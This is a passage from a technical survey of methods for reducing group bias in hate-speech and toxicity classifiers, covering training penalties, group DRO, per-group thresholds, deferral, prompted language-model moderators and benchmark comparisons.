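Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, penalised the importance a model gives to identity terms. They measured the importance φ(*w*) of a word by how much the hate score drops when the word is hidden, averaged over many versions of the text in which a language model has rewritten the neighbouring words. The loss becomes

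*J* + α Σ φ(*w*)²

where the sum covers the listed terms in the text. Because φ averages over different neighbours, the model can still learn that a term is hateful in a particular combination.

They fine-tuned BERT on 24,353 posts from the social network Gab, using a list of 25 terms. To test for false alarms, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the terms and assumed all of them were harmless. The figures are averages of ten runs:

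| Method | Hateful posts caught | F1 on posts | Articles correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| Deleting the terms | 60.1% | 63.4 | 89.8% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.0% | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 69.4% | 66.7 | 90.1% |

The strong penalty cut false alarms on the articles from 22% to 10%, about as much as deleting the terms did, and the model still caught as many hateful posts as before. A replication by Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, had less favourable results. The weak penalty raised accuracy on the articles from 70.5% to 74.6%, but this gain was smaller than the typical variation between runs. For models trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the strong penalty raised accuracy from 92.3% to 95.4% in the original study but lowered it from 91.9% to 90.9% in the replication. Neither team compared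 error rates between groups, so the results concern false alarms on texts that name any group.

The method also depends on its word list. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, proposed a penalty that needs none. In each layer, BERT updates a token's embedding by mixing in information from all the tokens, and attention weights determine how much each contributes. If *a*ᵢⱼ is the normalised weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, the entropy of its attention is

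*H*ᵢ = −Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ log *a*ᵢⱼ

Entropy is high when a token draws on the whole sentence and low when it draws on only a few words. The method averages the entropy over the tokens in each layer, adds these averages across layers and subtracts α times the total from the loss. Training then favours embeddings that use more context for every word.

The team tested it on English and Italian tweets about women and on English tweets about several groups. They measured bias on templates with BPSN AUC, which is low when harmless texts about a group score higher than toxic background texts. For Italian, they translated Kennedy's list.

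| Method | Women, English: BPSN AUC | Women, English: F1 on real tweets | Women, Italian: BPSN AUC | Several groups: BPSN AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.666 | 69.6 | 0.475 | 0.671 |
| Kennedy's penalty | 0.766 | 57.4 | 0.459 | 0.556 |
| Kennedy's penalty without "woman" and "women" | 0.674 | 51.1 | – | – |
| Attention penalty | 0.752 | 70.9 | 0.487 | 0.713 |

Removing two words from Kennedy's list eliminated nearly all of its benefit on the English templates. The attention penalty did almost as well as the full list and kept its accuracy on real tweets. But in Italian, every method ranked the templates no better than chance, although the same models classified real tweets well. Like Kennedy's test, the experiment did not measure the group gap on real texts.

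Developers can also use attention entropy to find words to investigate. After ordinary fine-tuning, the words with the lowest average entropy in the English tweets about women included "girls", "shut" and "stupid".

### Training on the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss:

min over θ, max over *g* of *L*(*g*, θ)

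θ stands for the model's weights and *L*(*g*, θ) for the average loss on group *g*. A "group" here is usually a combination of group and label, such as harmless comments about Muslims. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an efficient algorithm for neural networks. It keeps a weight *q*(*g*) for each group and repeats three steps:

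1. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η*L*(*g*)), where η is a small step size.
2. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the model with the gradient of the group's loss, multiplied by *q*(*g*).

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each and have losses of 1.0 and 0.2. With η = 0.1, the weights become 0.52 and 0.48 after one round. If the losses stayed the same, the weights would be 0.69 and 0.31 after ten rounds. Group DRO keeps adjusting the weights according to each group's loss, whereas ordinary reweighting sets them in advance according to group size.

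Like reweighting, group DRO fails when the model memorises the training data and every group's loss is close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. When they trained long enough to fit the training data, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group only from 65.7% to 66.4%. With early stopping, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7% and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points.

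On Civil Comments, group DRO has shown no clear advantage over simpler methods. In the benchmark *WILDS* (2020), balancing toxic and harmless comments gave 69.2% accuracy on the worst group, and group DRO did about the same. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods, including group DRO, on 12 datasets, one of which was Civil Comments. The methods raised accuracy on the worst group only for some kinds of skew in the data, and raising it could lower other measures, such as worst-case precision. Protecting the listed groups also does not fully protect their overlaps. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) tested 72 groups that included pairs of identities, and every method, including group DRO, did worse on the worst of these than on the worst of the original 16.

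### Separate thresholds for each group

A developer who cannot retrain the model can still give each group its own threshold. In the toxicity filter from the section on measures, there are 200 toxic and 800 harmless comments about A, and 100 toxic and 900 harmless ones about B. The table shows what might happen if the site raises the threshold for A:

| | A, original threshold | A, higher threshold | B |
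|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments caught | 160 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 80 of 100 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 160 of 800 | 40 of 800 | 45 of 900 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The FPR gap is now zero. The site no longer removes 120 harmless comments about A, but it misses 40 more toxic ones. The change also creates a 20-point gap in the true positive rate (TPR), so A's members see more of the abuse aimed at them. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

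Equalized odds requires equal TPRs as well, and one threshold per group may not be enough. Each threshold gives a group one pair of FPR and TPR, and the two groups may have no useful pair in common. Hardt and colleagues therefore allow random choices, such as choosing at random between two thresholds for the same group, which gives error rates between those of the two. Among the rules that satisfy equalized odds, they choose the one with the lowest expected loss from errors.

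Suppose the site keeps the higher threshold for A. To match A's rates of 0.60 and 0.05 for B, the filter could randomly ignore about a quarter of its flags on comments about B and flag about 1% of the comments about B that it would otherwise let through. It would then catch 60 toxic comments about B instead of 80 and still flag 45 harmless ones, so B's members would see more abuse without any benefit to A's members.

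The method also needs to know the group of every new text, as *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out. A toxicity filter can look for identity terms, but it will miss some mentions, and some comments name several groups. The operator of a CV sorter would need each applicant's gender or ethnic origin. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) describes an alternative in which the decision rule uses a second model's estimate of the probability that a text belongs to each group.

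### Is it fair to use different thresholds?

Separate thresholds treat groups differently by design. If two comments both score 0.6, the site could publish the one about group A and remove the one about group B. One reply is that a single threshold already treats the groups differently if the model adds 0.2 to the score of any comment that mentions group A, and that a higher threshold for group A corrects this error.

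But harmless comments about A might score higher for another reason, such as coming from angrier debates. The higher threshold would then allow angrier comments about A than about B. Hardt and colleagues show that developers cannot use error rates to tell these explanations apart. They construct two cases with identical statistics for scores, groups and outcomes. In one, the score uses group membership, and the correction removes its influence. In the other, the score uses only a relevant fact, such as an applicant's wealth in a loan decision, and the correction introduces a penalty for belonging to one group. A developer therefore has to examine why the scores differ, for example by swapping identity terms in the comments.

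A second objection applies to any method that aims for equality. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term "levelling down" for making a better-served group worse off without helping anyone else, as happened to B above. They argue that this harms people only to satisfy a formula and is rarely justified in practice. Raising the threshold for A alone is different, because it misses more abuse but also allows more harmless comments to be published.

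Levelling down can even improve a model's score on measures of the gap. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) compares a model whose TPRs range from 0.50 to 0.60 across groups with one whose TPRs range from 0.65 to 0.95. The first has the smaller gap, although every group does better under the second.

A classifier that satisfies equalized odds can do no better for any group than for the worst-served one. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this loss of accuracy for better-served groups, because it gives an operator who wants accuracy a reason to collect better data about the worst-served group. This works only if the lower accuracy hurts the operator enough to make it act, and on a website much of the harm falls on users.

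Mittelstadt and colleagues would instead set a minimum standard for every group. A site might require the filter to catch at least 75% of the toxic comments about each group. B's threshold could stay where it is, and A's could rise only until A's TPR fell to 75%. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests keeping the goal of equality but adding a baseline for each group, which rules out levelling down the better-off group. A third option is to judge a classifier by its worst-served group, as group DRO does in training. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) criticises an earlier proposal of this kind for not explaining why the rule should apply to groups.

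Some losses are unavoidable when places are limited. If an employer can interview only 50 people, inviting more women means inviting fewer men. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates these losses from those the fairness method adds.

### Three training methods compared

Surana tested training methods together with steps a site might take after training. The experiment included three DistilBERT models, one with ordinary training, one with reweighting and one with group DRO. The first two are the models discussed in earlier sections. Surana used 200,000 comments from Civil Comments, with 20,000 set aside for validation and 20,000 for testing. Overall AUC was 0.940 with ordinary training, 0.926 with reweighting and 0.928 with group DRO.

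Surana measured calibration error by sorting the predictions into 15 bins and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy across the bins. The calibration gap is this error for comments that mention a group minus the error for the 18,217 test comments that mention none.

| Group mentioned | Test comments | BPSN AUC: ordinary | Reweighted | Group DRO | Calibration gap: ordinary | Reweighted | Group DRO |
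|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 276 | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Black | 146 | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.839 | 0.085 | 0.230 | 0.027 |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.061 | 0.092 | −0.014 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 | 0.087 | 0.153 | −0.004 |
| Jewish | 83 | 0.850 | 0.928 | 0.883 | 0.134 | 0.160 | 0.011 |
| Christian | 474 | 0.912 | 0.972 | 0.938 | 0.032 | 0.049 | −0.008 |
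| Women | 566 | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.892 | 0.029 | 0.069 | 0.007 |
| Men | 506 | 0.865 | 0.925 | 0.885 | 0.033 | 0.085 | 0.010 |

Ordinary training looked well calibrated overall, with an average error of 0.013, but its confidence was less reliable for every group in the table. Reweighting ranked comments better but widened all eight calibration gaps. Group DRO closed the gaps, but only by being badly calibrated everywhere, and its error on comments that mention no group rose from 0.010 to 0.118.

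The small size of the groups inflates the calibration gaps. With 83 comments spread over 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error by chance, whereas chance adds almost nothing in a sample of 18,217. Part of the 0.134 for comments about Jewish people may be noise. The rise from 0.077 to 0.232 for white people is more reliable, because both figures come from the same 276 comments and their confidence intervals do not overlap.

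Both fairness methods also made some confident mistakes that ordinary training had avoided. Reweighting lowered the average score of harmless comments about white people from 0.214 to 0.129, but it scored 3.8% of them above 0.99. Group DRO scored 3.3% that high, and ordinary training scored none. These percentages amount to only six or seven comments for each method, but a site that automatically deletes anything above 0.99 would remove them. One harmless comment, which compared how often police shoot white and black people, scored 0.68 with ordinary training, 0.99 with reweighting and 0.98 with group DRO.

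### Adjusting the scores and thresholds afterwards

Surana first tried temperature scaling, which divides the model's logits by a constant *T* to make it more or less confident. The best value of *T* on the validation data was 1 for all three models, so the method changed nothing. Dividing every logit by the same constant cannot correct errors that differ between groups. It also cannot undo the general upward shift that group DRO had produced in the scores of harmless comments, because it moves scores above 0.5 and scores below 0.5 in opposite directions. Subtracting a constant from the logits might have corrected the shift, but Surana did not test this.

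For the model with ordinary training, Surana also chose a separate threshold for each group to bring its error rate as close as possible to that of comments mentioning no group. The table gives the gaps in error rate on the test comments, in percentage points:

| Group mentioned | Threshold of 0.5 | Own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| White | 19.9 | 19.7 |
| Muslim | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| Christian | 3.8 | 3.0 |
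| Women | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Men | 5.1 | 4.7 |

The thresholds hardly helped, and for two groups they widened the gap. Surana attributes this to some harmless comments scoring as high as toxic ones, so that no threshold can separate them. The small validation groups may also have led to poorly chosen thresholds. The test is also harder than the one Hardt and colleagues had in mind, because it compares overall error rates, and a threshold can trade one kind of error for the other, as in the worked example, without reducing their total.

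### Deferring uncertain cases to people

A site can also let the model decide only when it is confident and send the other comments to moderators. Surana measured confidence as the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the toxicity score. The next table shows the results for ordinary training, again with gaps in percentage points:

| Share the model decides | Overall error | White: gap | Muslim: gap | Women: gap | Men: gap |
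|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | 19.9 | 9.3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 90% | 2.41% | 13.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 1.26% | 13.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| 70% | 0.75% | 11.4 | 3.7 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

Sending 30% of comments to moderators cut the overall error rate by 86%. It closed the gaps for women and men and most of the gap for Muslims. For comments about white people, the error rate on those the model still classified remained about 12%, because it made many of its mistakes with high confidence.

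Deferral can raise a group's error rate among the comments that are still classified automatically. Suppose a filter misclassifies 10 of 100 comments that mention a group, 8 of them with high confidence. If it sends the 30 least certain comments to moderators, including the other 2 mistakes, it will misclassify 8 of the remaining 70, and its error rate will rise from 10% to 11.4%.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this problem in several kinds of data. When BERT classified only the half of its sentence pairs it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On Civil Comments, where they grouped comments by whether the text was toxic and whether it mentioned Christianity, accuracy for the worst group sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the model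 deferred more.

The two studies had different results when group DRO was combined with deferral. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, group DRO made deferral work for the worst group as well, because the model's confidence became similarly reliable across groups. In Surana's, the overall error rate rose as the model deferred more comments. Differences in set-up could explain this. Jones and colleagues used four combinations of label and mention on Civil Comments, while Surana used many more, some of them very small. Surana also reports that comments mentioning no group ended up with 83% of the weight, even with a smaller step size, so the training may not have focused on the groups it was supposed to help. A developer who combines group DRO with deferral should therefore check which groups end up with most of the weight and measure each group's error rate at the planned level of deferral.

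## Classifying by prompting a large language model

Most of the methods so far change training data, embeddings or weights. A developer who prompts a large language model usually has no training set for the task and, with a rented model, no access to the weights. Companies that run an open model can still edit its activations, as Karvonen and Marks did for hiring decisions. Everyone else has to work through the prompt and the way they query the model. They can:

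- instruct the model to judge the message and not the group it mentions
- define the label, for example by listing the protected attributes
- add solved examples
- write down exceptions, such as quoted abuse
- query the model again with another group in the text, or ask a second model.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) cites earlier studies in which changes to a prompt's punctuation, capitalisation and order of examples affected a model's accuracy. A developer should therefore measure the gap between groups again after every change to the prompt, just as after retraining.

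### How far platforms have moved

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of content review for certain formats by the end of the year (The News International, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, 2026). Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the new systems often misread nuance, particularly in languages other than English (Harrison Dupré, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. These averages could hide large differences between groups. Perspective, the toxicity classifier that Borkan and colleagues tested, is being phased out, and Chance and Chang expect language models to replace it.

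### The same statement about seven groups

HateCheck (2021) is a set of 3,728 short English test cases for hate speech classifiers. Its creators found that fine-tuned BERT classifiers misclassified abuse of women about twice as often as abuse of other groups. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) used HateCheck to test four prompted models in September 2026. They selected 421 templates that HateCheck fills with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 are not. The prompt named the task and the two permitted labels, and asked for a confidence score and a short reason, but did not define hate speech.

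To isolate the effect of the group's name, Wang and Song calculated each group's excess error:

Δ(*g*) = (1/|*T*|) Σₜ ( *e*(*t*, *g*) − ⅙ Σ *e*(*t*, *h*) )

*T* is the set of templates, and *e*(*t*, *g*) is 1 if the model misclassifies template *t* filled with group *g*, and 0 if the model is correct. The inner sum covers the six other groups *h*. The formula gives the excess false negative rate when *T* contains hateful templates and the excess false positive rate when it contains harmless ones.

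Suppose there are ten hateful templates. A model misses two only for women, one for women and three other groups, and one only for Muslims. The differences for women are 1, 1, 0.5 and −0.17 for these four templates and 0 for the other six. Their average over all ten is 0.23, so the excess false negative rate for women is 23 percentage points.

This measure, like the counterfactual gap, compares texts that differ only in the identity term. It also uses the correct label, so it measures errors rather than changes in score. Like any template test, it cannot measure the group gap on real posts.

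The table gives the excess false negative rates in percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful cases a model catches and the share of harmless cases it lets through.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Women | Women, with definition | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
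| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 | – | −0.2 |

Hy4's gap of 8.3 points means that it missed about 27 more statements about women than about the average other group. The 95% confidence interval is 5.4 to 11.2 points for Hy4 and 2.3 to 6.6 points for DeepSeek. The model with the lowest balanced accuracy had the smallest gap for women, so a developer who chose a model by overall accuracy would not have learned about this gap.

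The models' stated reasons suggest that when they missed hate speech against women, they often treated it as personal dislike rather than an attack on a group. Hy4 labelled "I have so much disdain for these women" as not hateful and called it personal dislike, but it labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech against a protected group. Hy4 missed 30 templates for women that it caught for another group. In 22 of them, it described the version about women as personal or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status for another group's version. DeepSeek showed the same contrast in 9 of 16 templates. A model's stated reason may not describe how it reached the label, and Wang and Song treat it only as the criterion the model gives to readers of its decision.

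Some of these misses are debatable. "Women like you" is a common way to address one person, so a reader may hear it as more personal than "trans people like you". But Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is clearly about women in general. All four models that Wang and Song tested come from Chinese companies.

### What a definition changes

Wang and Song then added to the prompt HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex among the protected attributes. The gap for women remained clearly above zero in Hy4 and DeepSeek, and neither reduction was statistically significant. The intervals are wide enough to allow a reduction of up to about four points, so the definition may help somewhat. Choosing MiniMax instead of Hy4 made a bigger difference than adding the definition.

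The definition also raised Hy4's excess false negative rate for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It names national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and the model missed 13 statements it had caught before, on the ground that the definition did not list immigrants. A developer who writes a list of protected groups therefore has to check the groups left off it as well as those on it.

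### False alarms and reclaimed slurs

On the full HateCheck set, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people, against at most 3.6% for any other group. Most of this gap arose because HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, for only some groups. Reclaimed slurs accounted for 8 of GLM's 13 false alarms about Black people. On the identical templates, GLM's excess false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 points, or three to four statements out of 96, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

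The comparison was uneven, but the errors on reclaimed slurs are real, and they silence the people the filter should protect. Chance and Chang studied these errors using 300 posts that each contained a slur against Black people, gay men or women. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, assuming that its author belonged to the group. The researchers compared those judgments with those of eight language models, most of them from 2024 and four of them built for moderation.

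Agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa, lay between −0.10 and 0.30 over all posts. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the slur against Black people, it was negative for almost every model. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been about 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only with definitions in the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but it was designed to check requests to chatbots and was not prompted about reclamation.

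Definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use raised the F1 of four models and lowered it for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. ShieldGemma, a Google model that scores a text against a written policy, improved the most, from 0.45 to 0.64. Adding a sentence that allowed reclaimed language lowered its average score by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Part of the gain therefore came from greater leniency towards both kinds of post, which a higher threshold would also have produced.

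### Dialect

Swapping identity terms cannot reveal bias against a dialect, because a text in African American English (AAE) may not name any group. The most direct evidence on classification is still Törnberg's test, in which nearly every language model rated AAE more harshly.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, looked for the associations behind such ratings. They took 260 sentences in AAE with equivalents in Standard American English, and added versions in Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English. They presented each sentence to ten open models as the words of a prospective tenant, neighbour or roommate, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to adjectives such as "reliable" and "shady" as descriptions of the speaker.

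On average, negative adjectives were about 17% more probable after AAE than after the standard American version, about 13% more probable after Nigerian Pidgin, and about 15% less probable after Nigerian Standard English. Since both Nigerian varieties suggest the same nationality, Abdullah and Orji conclude that a dialect's prestige matters independently of the speaker's identity.

The effects are small, only modestly larger than those from swapping trivial details, such as whether a person likes red or blue. Their direction was consistent for AAE, which made the negative adjectives more probable in all ten models in the roommate test and in nine in the neighbour test. The evidence for Pidgin is weaker, because it made "loud" and "quiet" more probable by almost the same amount, which is not a coherent stereotype. In addition, a language model wrote the Nigerian versions, although two native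 speakers checked them. The experiment measured word probabilities, so it doesn't show how often a decision would change.

Training on human preferences may add to the problem. Developers use reward models to score a language model's answers during this training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences less well on texts in African American English than on texts in mainstream English. The reward models also steered conversations towards mainstream English, even when the user wrote in African American English.

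### Which older findings still hold

Some of the prompted models of 2026 still show the gap in recognising abuse of women that was first seen in fine-tuned BERT, and some still rate African American English (AAE) more harshly. High overall accuracy still doesn't show that a model's errors are equal across groups.

Large language models make fewer of the crudest false alarms than earlier classifiers did. Garg and colleagues' network treated "Some people are gay" as toxic, whereas the models that Wang and Song tested flagged few harmless template sentences and showed little difference between groups. Real posts are harder for large language models to classify. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GLM-5.2 a written policy and 500 posts from HateXplain, a dataset of Twitter and Gab posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Of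 the 137 posts that mentioned a protected group without being hateful, Gemini labelled 41% as hate speech and GLM-5.2 labelled 55%. Many of these posts were offensive in some other way, so they are a stricter test than the templates.

The bias concerning women seems to have reversed. Park and colleagues' classifiers, trained on skewed tweets, misclassified harmless sentences about women as sexist. In the HateXplain test, both prompted models had a lower false-alarm rate for posts about women than for any other group with more than ten posts, and on HateCheck two of the four models missed more abuse of women. Skewed labels do not explain the newer pattern, because the prompted models were given no labelled examples for the task.

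The usefulness of deferring uncertain cases to people also depends on the model. MiniMax reported a confidence of at least 0.9 on 84% of its HateCheck errors, so moderators would rarely have seen them. GLM's and DeepSeek's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better. The models were about equally confident in their errors for every group, so a confidence threshold would not single out the missed abuse of women.

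### Asking again

Querying a model again helps little if it repeats its mistake. When Chance and Chang queried each model three times, Llama 3.1, WildChat and Gemma 2 gave practically the same reasons every time. A second model can help if it makes different errors. MiniMax would probably catch most of the statements about women that Hy4 missed. But a majority vote would not correct errors that all the models share. All four of Wang and Song's models misclassified the same 26 HateCheck cases, when about three would be expected if their errors were independent. Of these, 24 were abuse of an individual or a group without protected status, such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck does not count as hate speech.

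Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, use further queries to make scores more equal across groups. Their method, FairToT, replaces the group in a sentence with a placeholder and asks the model how likely the sentence is to be implicit hate speech. It then asks the same about a version for each group and subtracts the placeholder's score from each group's score. From these differences it calculates a risk:

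*R* = ½ · min(θ(S), 0.25)/0.25 + ½ · θ(E)

θ(S) is the variance of the differences across groups within the sentence. θ(E) measures how much each group's difference varies from sentence to sentence, averaged over groups. If *R* is at least 0.35, a second prompt tells the model to judge the meaning without regard to the group and to keep all the scores within 0.02 of each other.

On Latent Hatred, a set of tweets from extremist accounts, the average variance within a sentence fell from 0.11–0.12 to about 0.0001 with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. The prompt almost guarantees this reduction, because it instructs the model to give nearly equal scores and then add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 in turn so that they are not identical. Those three offsets alone have a variance of 0.000067, almost exactly the variance in many of the tests.

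Ren and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and all their test sentences were implicit hate speech, so a model that scored every sentence at 0.02 would have passed. The method also does not allow for sentences that are insulting about one group and harmless about another.

The trigger may also miss ordinary cases. The paper illustrates bias with scores of 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82 for three groups. Their variance is 0.006, and with a typical θ(E) of 0.15 the risk is 0.09, far below the threshold of 0.35. To reach that threshold, half of the groups would have to score about 0.1 and the others about 0.85. A site with a cutoff of 0.8 would treat the version scoring 0.69 differently from the other two, yet FairToT would not change their scores. Asking about every group also multiplies the computation needed for each decision. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues tested fairness instructions in prompts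 alongside other methods. The next section compares the results.

### Learning written exceptions

Badhe and Tiwari keep the policy text fixed and add a "decision playbook", a short list of rules learned from 240 to 480 labelled examples. The procedure, called LEDGER, works as follows:

1. The classifier labels the examples using the policy alone.
2. A stronger model studies the errors and writes about ten rules. Exceptions come before the rules that define violations, and each rule states when it does not apply.
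3. The classifier labels the examples again and cites the rule it used.
4. The program counts how many errors each rule corrected and how many right answers it spoiled. It keeps reliable rules, has the stronger model revise doubtful ones and deletes those that are useless or harmful.
5. After up to three rounds, it chooses the playbook with the best F1, with a penalty if false positives on posts about protected groups rise by more than 10 points.

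One learned exception covers reclaimed words in friendly talk among members of a group, unless the post expresses hostility towards that group. A moderator can read and dispute such a rule, unlike a change in a network's weights.

The table compares playbooks to two simpler ways of learning rules from the same kind of examples, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the classifier. SBIC is a dataset of posts with implied social bias. The false positives are non-hateful posts about protected groups that the model labelled as hate speech.

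| Prompt | HateXplain: accuracy | HateXplain: false positives | SBIC: accuracy | SBIC: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 60.2% | 40.9% | 73.1% | 7.4% |
| Policy and a flat list of rules | 58.8% | 7.3% | 77.4% | 44.4% |
| Policy and rules rewritten as a whole | 68.4% | 27.7% | 75.4% | 33.3% |
| Policy and playbook | 68.6% | 16.8% | 80.0% | 18.5% |

On HateXplain, the playbook more than halved the false positives and raised accuracy by eight points. The flat list cut false positives further, but it introduced 96 errors while correcting 89, and F1 for hate speech dropped from 72.0 to 57.7.

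On SBIC, the playbook had a false positive rate of 18.5%, compared with 7.4% for the policy alone. The test contained only 27 non-hateful posts about the groups, so the difference is five errors instead of two. An increase is still plausible, because the policy alone had mostly missed implied bias, so LEDGER generated more rules for catching violations, and its penalty allows a moderate rise in false positives. Other versions of the method had rates between 14.8% and 37.0%. The strictest version had the lowest rate, but its macro F1 was slightly below that of the policy alone.

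Fewer false positives overall did not mean equal rates. These are the results on HateXplain for the groups with more than ten posts:

| Group mentioned | Non-hateful posts | Policy only | With playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish people | 11 | 81.8% | 63.6% |
| African people | 23 | 60.9% | 34.8% |
| Muslims | 19 | 57.9% | 21.1% |
| Gay people | 29 | 31.0% | 0% |
| Refugees | 17 | 23.5% | 0% |
| Women | 29 | 13.8% | 0% |

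Every group benefited, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates only fell from 68 to 64 points. The figure for Jewish people is based on 11 posts, but the gap between African people and women also stayed large, at 35 points. Badhe and Tiwari did not report how much hate speech the model caught for each group, so the playbook could have made detection more unequal without their results showing it.

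The playbook also reduced false positives in models that were not used to write it, from 54.7% to 26.3% in GLM-5.2 and from 48.9% to 33.6% in Gemma 4. A site that changes its model supplier could therefore keep its playbook, provided it measures each group's errors again. The rules also inherit any bias in the labelled examples. If annotators have marked harmless AAE posts as hateful, LEDGER will count a rule that protects those posts as a source of errors and may delete it.

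## Comparing methods and choosing a model

Most of the results in the earlier sections come from separate experiments, so their figures cannot be compared directly to rank the methods. On BiasBios, the true positive rate (TPR) gaps of BERT classifiers before debiasing ranged from 7.5 points in Chen and colleagues' study to 19.8 in the study that introduced LEACE. A gap of 9 points after debiasing would be a large improvement in the LEACE study but an increase in Chen and colleagues' study. The teams prepared the biographies differently, and some fine-tuned the encoder while others left it frozen.

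### Equal conditions for every method

A fair comparison uses the same texts, the same encoder and the same amount of tuning for every method. Unequal tuning is hard to notice in a table of results. Researchers know their own method best, and may try many settings for it but only a few for the others.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) put 14 debiasing methods into one software package, *fairlib*, and tested eight of them. Four did better than in the papers that introduced them, which the team attributes to better tuning and selection. INLP, the iterative form of linear erasure, shows how much tuning and selection can matter. In Han and colleagues' 2021 comparison on happy and sad tweets, it had an accuracy of 68.5% and a gap of about 34 points (the root mean square of its TPR and FPR gaps). In *fairlib*, it had an accuracy of 73.3% and a gap of 14 points.

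Results also vary with the random seed, the number that sets a network's random choices in training. El Kacemi and colleagues trained LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal texts, with and without a debiasing penalty, using five seeds. The penalty lowered macro F1 with four of the seeds, and the average change was a loss of 1.4 points. With the other seed it raised macro F1 by 1.4 points, so a team that had run only that seed could have reported a gain.

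### A curve instead of a single point

Most methods have a setting for their strength, such as the weight of an adversary or the number of INLP rounds. A stronger setting usually narrows the gap between groups but lowers accuracy, so results from one setting per method depend partly on which settings were chosen. Researchers can instead run each method at many strengths and plot accuracy against the gap. The settings that no other setting beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) proposes summarising each method by the area under its curve, which avoids having to choose a setting.

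A company still has to choose one model to deploy. Suppose the developer of a CV sorter tries two methods, P and Q, at two strengths each. The last two columns of the table give each model's straight-line distance from an ideal model with no gap. For the first of these columns, the ideal model has 100% accuracy. For the second, it has 82%, the best accuracy in the table.

| Model | Accuracy | TPR gap | Distance, ideal of 100% | Distance, ideal of 82% |
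|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 82% | 16 | 24.1 | 16.0 |
| P, mild | 81% | 10 | 21.5 | 10.0 |
| P, strong | 77% | 9 | 24.7 | 10.3 |
| Q, mild | 79% | 8 | 22.5 | 8.5 |
| Q, strong | 75% | 4 | 25.3 | 8.1 |

The strong version of P is off the frontier, because the mild version of Q is better on both measures. Each of the other three treated models wins under some reasonable rule:

| Rule | Winner |
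|---|---|
| Smallest gap with an accuracy of at least 80% | P, mild |
| Smallest gap with an accuracy of at least 78% | Q, mild |
| Highest accuracy with a gap of at most 5 points | Q, strong |
| Shortest distance, ideal of 100% | P, mild |
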